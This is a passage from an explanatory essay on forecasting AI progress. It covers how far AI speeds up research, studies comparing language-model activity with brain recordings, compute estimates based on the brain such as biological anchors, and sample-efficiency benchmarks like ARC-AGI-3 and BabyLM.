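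There is some reason to want Anthropic's unpublished evidence on how much AI speeds up its research. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding it up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

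### When the line is too slow and when it is too fast

An exponential forecast assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If AI's help made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before, the horizon would take 17 months instead of 22 to complete the 6.2 doublings needed to reach one working year. It would also pass every finite length within 36 months, because the series 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + ... adds up to 36. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, reaching one working year would take 29 months.

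The forecast is too slow only if AI's contribution grows faster than new improvements get harder to find. The 3.6-month pace already includes whatever help AI gives today, so adding today's speed-up to it counts that help twice. Past data can't show whether this will happen. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and tested them on later ones. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best overall, but several accelerating curves did well on individual measures.

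Bottlenecks have the opposite effect. METR looked for one by comparing what people and agents achieve for the same money in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. Agents had budgets of up to $10,000 per run, but they were more cost-effective than people only up to a spending level between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved speed gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were thus better value only for small improvements, at least among models that are now a generation old.

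Compute is the other likely bottleneck. *METR time horizons* predicts that the fast pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending. METR's November figures show no sign of a slowdown yet. METR also reviewed Anthropic and found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view changed several times as it received more detail.

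At the current pace, the horizon would reach about 270 hours in twelve months, 2.9 doublings short of a working year. If spending on compute then levelled off and this slowed the horizon's growth to a quarter of its present pace, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, those doublings would take about 42 months instead of 10.

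## Whether model activity matches brain activity

Forecasters can extend a capability trend without knowing how AI models work inside. But people who argue about whether the trend will reach human ability often cite comparisons between models and brains. One way to compare them is to give a person and a language model the same text and check whether activity inside the model resembles activity in the person's brain.

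### How researchers calculate a brain score

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used the standard method. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood oxygen that follow activity in nearby neurons. Every two seconds it took an image of the brain, divided into cubes 2.6 millimetres wide called voxels. The analysis had four steps:

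1. The researchers ran transcripts of the stories through a language model and recorded the activity in one of its layers, the successive stages that process the text. For each word, this activity is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.
2. They matched each brain image with the model's activity 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier, because blood flow lags behind the neurons.
3. For each voxel, they used linear regression to find a weight for each of the model's numbers, so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to the recorded signal.
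4. They used those weights to predict the voxel's signal during stories they had kept out of the regression, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals.

The brain score is this correlation, averaged over voxels. Researchers usually repeat the procedure for every layer and report the best one. If X is the table of the model's activity, y is the voxel's signal and w is the list of weights, the regression minimises

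‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because brain recordings are noisy. To estimate the highest possible score, called the noise ceiling, Antonello and colleagues played one test story ten times and averaged the responses. Noise varies from one hearing to the next, while the response to the story should repeat. With n hearings, the ceiling is

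1/√(1 + (noise power/signal power)/n)

If the noise has ten times the variance of the signal, averaging over ten hearings gives a ceiling of 1/√2, or about 0.71. A correlation of 0.35 would then be about half the highest correlation any model could achieve. Other researchers estimate the ceiling by measuring how well some people's brain activity predicts another person's.

A high brain score means that a weighted sum of the model's activations can predict the brain's response well. The brain and the model could still compute the information they share in quite different ways.

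### What the recordings can resolve

A voxel of this size contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so fMRI can locate activity to within a few millimetres but can't show what individual cells do. Its timing is also poor. A podcast can contain five or six words in the two seconds between images, and the blood response is so slow that the signals from neighbouring words blur together.

Electrodes placed directly on the brain record activity with much finer timing. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) averaged electrical activity over 200-millisecond windows, moving the window forward 25 milliseconds at a time. This is fast enough to separate activity before a word begins from activity afterward. But these recordings require patients who already have electrodes for medical reasons, often epilepsy,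 and the electrodes cover only part of the brain. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, also has good timing but locates activity less precisely.

### The founding results

In the best-known comparison, *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) tested 43 models against three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, did best. In one dataset, recorded while ten people read short passages in a scanner, it accounted for 100% of the explainable variation, meaning the variation left after allowing for noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match brain activity more closely, which the team interpreted as evidence that the brain's language system works by prediction too. Untrained models with random parameters also scored surprisingly well,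 and the team suggested that the transformer design might itself favour brain-like processing.

Goldstein and colleagues tested more directly whether the brain predicts upcoming words. Nine patients with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast while 1,339 electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers found that activity up to 800 milliseconds before a word began carried information about that word. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, brain activity before the word fitted that prediction, while activity afterwards fitted the word the patients heard. The researchers concluded that brains and language models both predict upcoming words, produce a surprise signal when a prediction fails, and represent each word according to its context, but acknowledged that the internal mechanisms differ.

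Similar work on vision came first. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) describes an early network, trained to turn sensory information into movement, whose units responded much like neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex. In 2014, several teams, including Yamins and colleagues, found that activity in image-recognition networks resembled activity in the brain's visual areas. According to *Applicability of scaling laws to vision encoding models* (2023), predictions of visual activity improve roughly with the logarithm of the number of brain images used to fit them. But *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which image networks with very different designs and training goals all predicted visual activity about equally well. A good match therefore does little to show which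 network, if any, processes images the way a brain does.

### Larger models and wider layers

If models became steadily more brain-like as they grew, that would give some support to the view that scaling leads towards human-like intelligence. Antonello and colleagues compared six models from the OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Overall, the brain score rose by about 4.4% for each tenfold increase in size. It rose by about 15% from the smallest model to the one with 30 billion parameters, then levelled off.

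The researchers think the plateau may come from the regression rather than the models. Each layer of the 30-billion-parameter model produces 7,168 numbers per word. With four time delays, the regression has to find 28,672 weights per voxel from about 33,000 brain images. The next larger model, with 66 billion parameters, produces 9,216 numbers per word, so the regression needs 36,864 weights per voxel, more than there are images. It then fits noise more easily and predicts brain activity for new stories less well. Using brain data from ten times as many stories raised the score by 122%, far more than using larger models did.

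### Grammar and thought

A model might match the brain's handling of grammar without matching its handling of ideas. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum, 2023) calls knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns formal competence. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) links this ability to achieving goals and to thinking that may not involve language. Formal competence is enough to notice the grammatical mistake in "Jefferson were President after Washington", but working out that Adams must have left office before Jefferson took over requires functional competence.

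Language and reasoning rely on different parts of the brain. The language network, a set of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds strongly to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic. People with damage confined to these areas can lose language and still do mathematics, reason and understand what other people are thinking.

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' match with the brain's language network develops during training. The study examined eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points each over about 300 billion tokens of training. It used only the 128 units in each model that responded most selectively to sentences, so that wider models would have no advantage.

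The brain score stayed near its untrained level for about the first 128 million tokens. It then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and stayed roughly level for the rest of training. Scores on grammar tests followed a similar path and levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, while scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept rising. When the number of units was held fixed, larger models did not reliably match the brain better. Once the models could predict text better than people can, their word-by-word errors stopped tracking how long people take to read each word.

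*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026) found the same link to grammar in a different way. Language depends more on the left half of the brain than on the right. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024), compared 28 models and found that larger ones predicted brain activity better, especially on the left. The 2026 paper followed a single model with 7 billion parameters through training. The model's predictions abruptly became more accurate for the left half than for the right, over the same stretch of training in which it learned grammar. This difference did not follow the model's progress in arithmetic, matching brackets, or school mathematics and science. The link to grammar also held for French and Chinese listeners.

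This is good evidence about what the match with the language network reflects, but weaker evidence about how brain-like models are in general, because AlKhamissi and colleagues focused on the part of the brain where grammar should matter most. They point out that models might come to resemble the areas responsible for reasoning, or for understanding other minds, later in training. That resemblance would be more relevant to whether scaling can produce human-level ability, but they did not design their experiment to detect it.

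### Where the match levels off

In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that matches brain activity as well as larger ones do. They used fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories, and models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters from three families. Models with 3 billion parameters matched brain activity as well as those with 7 to 14 billion, while those with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average score divided by the noise ceiling was the same at 3 and 14 billion parameters, and 0.07 lower at 1.5 billion.

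They also compressed the models, either by storing parameters less precisely or by deleting the smallest ones. Most methods left the brain score nearly unchanged, as did deleting up to a quarter of the parameters. But compression made the models worse at handling grammar, word forms and the links between sentences.

Models and brains may also process language in a similar order. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, used MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. For nine layers of each model, they measured how long after the start of a word the layer best matched brain activity. Early layers matched early brain responses, and deeper layers matched later ones. Within the Pythia family, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match rose from 0.44 at 14 million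 parameters, which could easily be chance, to 0.96 at 12 billion. The gains flattened among the largest models. Giving a model more of the preceding text also strengthened the correlation, from 0.19 with no context to 0.93 with 1,000 words.

| Study | Brain recordings | Model sizes (parameters) | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonello and colleagues | fMRI, whole cortex | 125 million to 175 billion | Match improves up to about 30 billion |
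| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Five datasets, language network | 14 million to 6.9 billion | No reliable effect with 128 units per model |
| Raugel and colleagues | MEG | 14 million to 12 billion | Match and order both improve, then flatten |
| Oota and colleagues | fMRI, whole brain and language areas | 1 to 14 billion | Match improves up to about 3 billion |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. A larger model usually has wider layers, which give the regression more numbers from which to predict brain activity. When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed this advantage, the benefit of size largely disappeared. Lin and colleagues accounted for width by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same width, and the benefit of size shrank or even reversed, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and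 colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies. Raugel and colleagues reduced every layer to 50 numbers and still found a benefit of size, but they did the opposite regression, predicting the model's activity from the brain's, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others.

The disagreement over whether the plateau comes at 3 billion or 30 billion parameters is harder to explain. Oota and colleagues had 3,737 brain images per person to fit their regressions, about a ninth as many as Antonello and colleagues, so they could have missed a small advantage for wide models. But Antonello and colleagues found that larger models tended to do better even with only an hour of recordings, so a lack of data may not be the whole explanation.

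In either case, larger models match brain activity only slightly better, and the gains fade well below the size of today's leading models, even though models' abilities have kept growing far beyond that point. Brain scores are therefore poor evidence of whether scaling has stopped working or whether a model is approaching human ability. These experiments also all used models whose internal activity outsiders can read, which excludes most of the strongest current systems.

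### Shortcuts to a high score

A model can get a high brain score for reasons that have little to do with language. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used. They first objected to how researchers divide the recordings between fitting and testing.

Brain signals change slowly, so recordings made close together tend to be similar whatever the person is reading. If a researcher randomly splits a passage's sentences into training and test sets, they might fit the regression to the second and fourth sentences and test it on the third. The regression can then do quite well simply by giving neighbouring sentences similar predictions. Schrimpf and colleagues had used such shuffled splits. It is safer to hold out whole passages or stories for testing.

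To show how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no information about language, only about which recordings came from the same passage and how close together they were. With shuffled splits, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did on the dataset of short passages. In a later, larger analysis by Hadidi and colleagues, the same model accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL explained in that dataset, over 50% in recordings from electrodes, and nearly all of it in recordings of people listening to stories.

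With whole passages held out, the simple model necessarily scored zero, and GPT2-XL still scored above it. But several of the founding results disappeared. Among models that use context, those that predicted the next word better no longer had higher brain scores. With shuffled splits, GPT2-XL's early and late layers had matched the brain best on the short passages, but its middle layers did best when whole passages were held out.

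Much of the remaining match had simple explanations too. Hadidi and colleagues tried to predict brain activity from the position of a sentence or word, the number of words, and a fixed list of numbers representing each word's meaning regardless of context. On the short passages, these accounted for over 85% of the brain activity that GPT2-XL explained, and adding GPT2-XL to them significantly improved the predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels. On the other two datasets, position and word rate alone accounted for at least 80%.

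Sentence length and position also explain why untrained models do well. Feghhi and colleagues represented each sentence by summing the model's activity over its tokens. In an untrained GPT2-XL, each token's activity has a slightly positive average, so longer sentences have larger sums. The model also marks each token's position with numbers that are random before training but still distinguish one position from another. Feghhi and colleagues found that an untrained model predicted nothing in the passages dataset beyond what length and position did. AlKhamissi and colleagues kept whole topics apart when splitting the data, which halved trained models' raw scores, and untrained models still scored about half as well as trained ones. They attribute the untrained models' scores to the way the models combine words. But information about position was among the design features that helped most,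 which fits the simpler explanation of length and position.

The same problem affects Hosseini and colleagues' report that models trained on about as much language as a child hears match the brain nearly as well as models trained on far more. Hadidi and colleagues point out that, with shuffled splits, a model trained on no text can do just as well on the same data.

These criticisms are convincing for the three datasets, but they don't apply to the whole field. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found shuffled splits in only one. They also say that other research tends to support a real link between predicting words and predicting brain activity. Position may partly reflect something linguistic, since activity at many electrodes builds up over a sentence as its meaning takes shape. With so few recordings, the regression may also put a large model at a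 disadvantage against a handful of simple features.

Antonello and colleagues avoided the main problems. They tested on whole stories and left the first 100 seconds of each out of the scores, because they had noticed that signals in some voxels drift during the first minute or so of a scan. When a model has a long context, its activity can reflect how recently the story began and so predict this drift. This can raise the model's score by up to 20%, more than the entire gain they found from larger models.

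Another defence, from Parra, is that models with a similar design and training task did not match brain activity when they were trained on proteins instead of text. This rules out the possibility that any trained transformer would match. But a protein model never learns what words mean, so the test doesn't show whether language models match the brain because they process sentences in a similar way or because they hold similar information about individual words.

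### A robust match with an uncertain cause

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (May 2026), Yang, He and colleagues used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. In all three languages, language models predicted activity across much of the brain, and these areas overlapped considerably between languages.

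Yang and colleagues think the match between model and brain activity mostly reflects information about words that survives as text passes through a model. If the match came from shared processing, different layers should match different brain areas, and representing words in context should improve the match a great deal. They found that early and late layers predicted much the same areas well, and that representations that used context did not consistently beat fixed ones. The layers' scores also did not track how surprising each word was to the model or how much a layer compressed information.

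*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, by Antonello and Huth, raises a related problem for the theory that prediction explains the match. A model's last layers are best at predicting the next word, but its middle layers usually fit the brain best. Models and brains may instead match because both have found features of language that are useful for many purposes.

Raugel and colleagues' finding about order is the strongest evidence for shared processing, but it seems to contradict the three-language study. The choice of models may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues relied mainly on versions of BERT, which reads the words on both sides of a gap, and Raugel and colleagues found a much weaker order in models of that kind. But Yang and colleagues report that their result also holds for other designs. Timing may also contribute, because fMRI is too slow to detect a sequence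 that unfolds within a second of each word. The MEG result comes from only three listeners, and each correlation is based on only nine layers. Both findings could be right if deeper layers match later activity in largely the same brain areas.

### Models trained to lose the match

If the match were only a by-product of sentence length and position, removing it should do little harm. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested this on small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. They trained each model to keep predicting the words of a story while making its internal activity as useless as possible for predicting the brain activity of people reading that story. For comparison, they trained other models in the same way but with the brain images in the wrong order, so there was no real match to remove. They kept only pairs of models, one from each group, that predicted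 words about equally well.

They then tested the models on more than 200 language datasets. The models trained to match brain activity less closely did worse overall, especially on meaning and grammar. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but doubtful for GPT-2. GPT-2's results narrowly missed statistical significance on one set of brain recordings (p = 0.055) and were inconsistent on the other, where the training had reduced the match less. Training models to match the brain better improved their scores.

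This is a good reply to the claim that brain scores reflect only trivial features, but a weaker one to Yang and colleagues. Information about word meanings helps with both predicting brain activity and doing well on language tests, so removing it would lower both scores even if brains and models processed it quite differently.

When Oota and colleagues compressed their models, the models' grammar got worse but their brain scores did not fall, which limits the conclusion further. Both experiments' results can hold if language ability needs the information that predicts brain activity but also needs other things that compression can destroy. Grammar and the match with the brain may therefore develop together in training, but a high brain score does not guarantee that a model's grammar is intact, let alone that the model can reason.

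## How brains and models differ in size, learning and data

Researchers also compare how many connections models and brains have, how much computation and power each uses, and how much experience each needs. Forecasters have used such figures since the 1980s to estimate when computers will match people. Critics of language models have used them to argue that the models learn poorly.

### Synapses and parameters

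A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions at which one neuron affects another. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so the brain has roughly 600 to 6,000 synapses for every GPT-3 parameter. People compare synapses with parameters because both determine how strongly one unit influences the next. Neuroscientists often summarise a synapse with a single number, its weight.

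*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes much that that number leaves out. A spike, the electrical pulse that a neuron sends, does not always release the chemicals that carry the signal across the synapse. A synapse's strength changes with recent activity, on several timescales at once, and other chemicals spread through the tissue and alter how whole groups of neurons respond. A model's parameter only multiplies its input by the same number every time. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, and the networks needed five to eight layers to do it well.

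In another respect, a parameter does more than a synapse. A standard language model uses all its parameters for every token, whereas most synapses are idle at any moment because most neurons fire about once a second or less. Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. Even a complete map of connections isn't enough to reproduce a nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

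### Operations per second

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. The work was for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to forecast AI. The main method multiplies an estimated 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by the 0.1 to 1 spikes each receives per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each spike gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

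Physics suggests an upper limit on how many operations the brain can perform per second. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit known as Landauer's principle. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, that is also the maximum number of operations per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough for a computer to match the brain, and puts the chance that it would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%, but stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus.

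One Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. It draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. A model the size of Chinchilla that writes 100 tokens a second performs about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a laboratory can already buy the raw computing power of a brain for tens of thousands of dollars, though it would also need enough memory and fast enough connections. The laboratory still lacks the software, which today means a trained model.

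### The brain as a yardstick

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early forecasts of this kind. In a 1998 article, he estimated that a computer needs about a billion (10⁹) operations per second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does. He multiplied this by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, to get 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had used a slightly lower figure and expected a supercomputer to match a person by about 2010. Supercomputers reached 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008, but nothing resembling human-level AI followed.

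In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked instead how much compute it would take to train such a system. Cotra's report used several reference points from biology, which it called anchors:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs between birth and adulthood.
- The network-size anchors estimate the cost of training a neural network that uses about as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well: seconds, hours or days, or years.
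- The evolution anchor is the computation in all the nervous systems that have existed since animals first had neurons, usually put at about 10⁴¹ operations.

The later Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of the compute implied by the network-size anchors. A network with 10¹⁴ parameters would need 20 times as many tokens as parameters, or 2 × 10¹⁵, and training it would take 6 × 10¹⁴ × 2 × 10¹⁵, or about 10³⁰, operations. If each piece of feedback took an hour of activity instead of a second, training would take 3,600 times as many operations.

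Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility and estimated when developers could afford each amount of compute, allowing for better algorithms. The report forecast the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, the report gave a 10% chance of such AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

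### Passing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would complete about 10²⁴ by age 32. Training GPT-3 took about a third of that total. PaLM took 2.5 times the brain's total in 2022, and GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times, but neither model could do everything a 32-year-old can.

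A human lifetime's worth of compute was therefore not enough with the methods of 2023. Cotra had expected this and given the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. Better methods might still make 10²⁴ operations enough, because people become competent adults with that many, if the estimate is right. The brain may learn more from each operation than current training methods do.

The estimate of how much computation a brain does in a lifetime is also very uncertain. Carlsmith's full range implies anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ operations. Training GPT-3 took 30 lifetimes of compute by the lowest estimate, while training GPT-4 took only about a fifth of a lifetime by the highest.

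### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, rejected this approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on 20 watts, but it doesn't follow that human-level AI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The compute required also depends on the method, and researchers keep inventing better ones. Yudkowsky therefore expected AI well before Cotra's date, probably through a new method that could not be predicted by assuming algorithms improve steadily.

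Defenders replied that the anchors still gave a rough upper bound, since they described ways of building AI that should work if nobody found a better one. An upper bound is a weaker claim than a forecast of 2052, and Yudkowsky thought people would treat the date as a forecast anyway.

Cotra moved the median date to 2040 in 2022, partly because AI that could automate AI research now seemed sufficient. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reviews the original assumptions, using a 2025 analysis by John Crox. Cotra had predicted spending and chip prices quite well. The big mistake was expecting algorithms to become only about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure for 2020 to 2025 is 3. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which implied about 1.7, and had then lowered the figure, but had warned that the algorithm estimate was the least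 researched part of the model.

Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, which makes a difference of about 230-fold after five years. When Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

Alexander considers the method largely vindicated, because progress has come from effective compute, as Cotra assumed, and no new approach has replaced deep learning. But the brain contributed less to the forecast than its name suggests. Alexander puts the distance to cross at about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold growth that takes 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes 12. Making the brain-based target a thousand times smaller would save only three years at the faster pace. (Cotra's own date was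 later than 22 years away because the report expected spending to grow more slowly in time.)

Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late, but so far he hasn't been right about the reason. The objection to the yardstick is harder to dismiss. The corrected model hasn't made a successful prediction just because it agrees with current opinion about 2030. Nobody will know whether the target was right until a system reaches it.

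### How connections change

If brains do learn more from each operation, the explanation may lie in how they adjust their connections. Language models use backpropagation, in which the training program works backwards from the error through the layers to find each parameter's share of the responsibility. A weight w between unit i and unit j in the next layer changes by

Δw = −η · δⱼ · aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activity of the sending unit, η is the learning rate and δⱼ is how much the final error would change if unit j received slightly more input. Computing δⱼ requires the δ values of all the units that j feeds into and the exact weights of the connections to them.

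The rules neuroscientists have found for how synapses change mostly use local information. In the simplest, which Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides are active together, so the change depends on the product of their activities, aᵢ · aⱼ, and not on a distant error. In a more precise version, the synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. According to Carlsmith, researchers can reliably produce this effect in a dish, but direct evidence from living brains is limited. Dopamine also signals whether things went better than expected, but it reaches many synapses at once and doesn't indicate which ones were responsible.

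Neurons have no known channel that carries an exact error signal δⱼ backwards, but a cruder signal might be enough. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that small networks can still learn if the error travels back through fixed random weights instead of the correct ones, although in later tests this method did much worse than backpropagation on hard image recognition. Researchers don't yet know whether the brain approximates backpropagation, so the difference in learning rules is not yet evidence that either system learns better.

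### Learning after training ends

People usually remember a new colleague's name days after learning it, but a language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so it can use new information only while that information is in the text it is processing. Training a finished model further on new material alone tends to damage its older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to one influential theory, the brain avoids this by storing new experiences quickly in the hippocampus and replaying them, often during sleep, to the cortex, which changes slowly.

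Fixed parameters limit a model less if it can learn well from text alone. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that Chollet (2026) introduced in March, tests this with unfamiliar games. A model gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the benchmark measures sample efficiency within a game, because the score depends on how many actions the model takes. The score for each level is (human actions/model actions)², capped at 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes twice as many actions as that player scores 25%.

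People could solve every game. In the table, the standard set-up lets models keep only the notes they choose to write. The other set-up uses features of the developer's own software that preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long records.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
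| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Mid-year | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. So models with fixed parameters can learn a new game very well when they have better memory.

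Models can also learn quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public. With memory features, the model took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The benchmark's creators had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

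Some of this progress may reflect practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. But that test predates GPT-6 Astra and covers only one family of puzzles. The games are also small, with fixed rules and clear goals, and none takes weeks, as learning a job does. Over weeks, notes and summaries may be a poor substitute for updating the model's parameters.

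### A hundred million words

Games of this kind measure how fast a trained model learns something new. They don't count the experience it took to produce that model. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) cites an estimate that a child may have heard about 100 million words by the age of 13. That is about 150,000 tokens for each word the child heard. (The paper describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give five.)

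The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, tests how much a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Its main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one allows 10 million. Since 2025 the rules have also limited models to about ten passes through the text, though *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that they do not limit the number of operations.

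The usual test of grammar is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The presidents were tired" and "The presidents was tired". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best BabyLM model scores 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and a majority vote among them scores 96%. Other research suggests that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words.

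The gap on common grammar is therefore small, and most of those 15 trillion tokens aren't needed to close it. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the 2025 round did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner overall. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a fourth round that adds Dutch and Chinese.

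The models do much worse on rarer constructions, which linguists have long used to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions, where guessing gives 50%. It barely beat chance at forming questions, even when trained on 50 million words. Models also learned about as much from Wikipedia as from the same amount of conversation with children. Bazin and colleagues infer that models and infants learn in different ways. They also point out that ten passes through the text give a model far more exposure than a child gets from hearing each sentence once.

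The larger amounts of text seem to provide other things, including breadth of knowledge and the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. No child of 13 knows the tax law of several countries. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal mechanism for learning from examples in a prompt develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the BabyLM limit. So although GPT-6 Astra can master a game in fewer moves than most people, it probably gained that skill through very inefficient earlier learning.

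### Evolution's share of the training

People often reply that the comparison is unfair to models because a baby inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a model starts from random numbers. On this view, pretraining has to provide both what a baby inherits and what a child learns.

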